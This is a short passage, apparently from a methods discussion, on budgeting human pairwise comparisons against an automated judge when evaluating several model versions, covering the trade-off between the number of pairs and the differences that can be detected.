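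Allocating more human comparisons to the prompts that the judge predicts worst is unlikely to help here, because a pilot of 100 is too small to identify those prompts. Comparing five models with each other would require ten pairs, with only 40 corrected comparisons per pair, barely above Arawjo's recommended minimum. The team could instead compare each of four new versions with the old one, using 100 comparisons per version, but would then detect only large differences.
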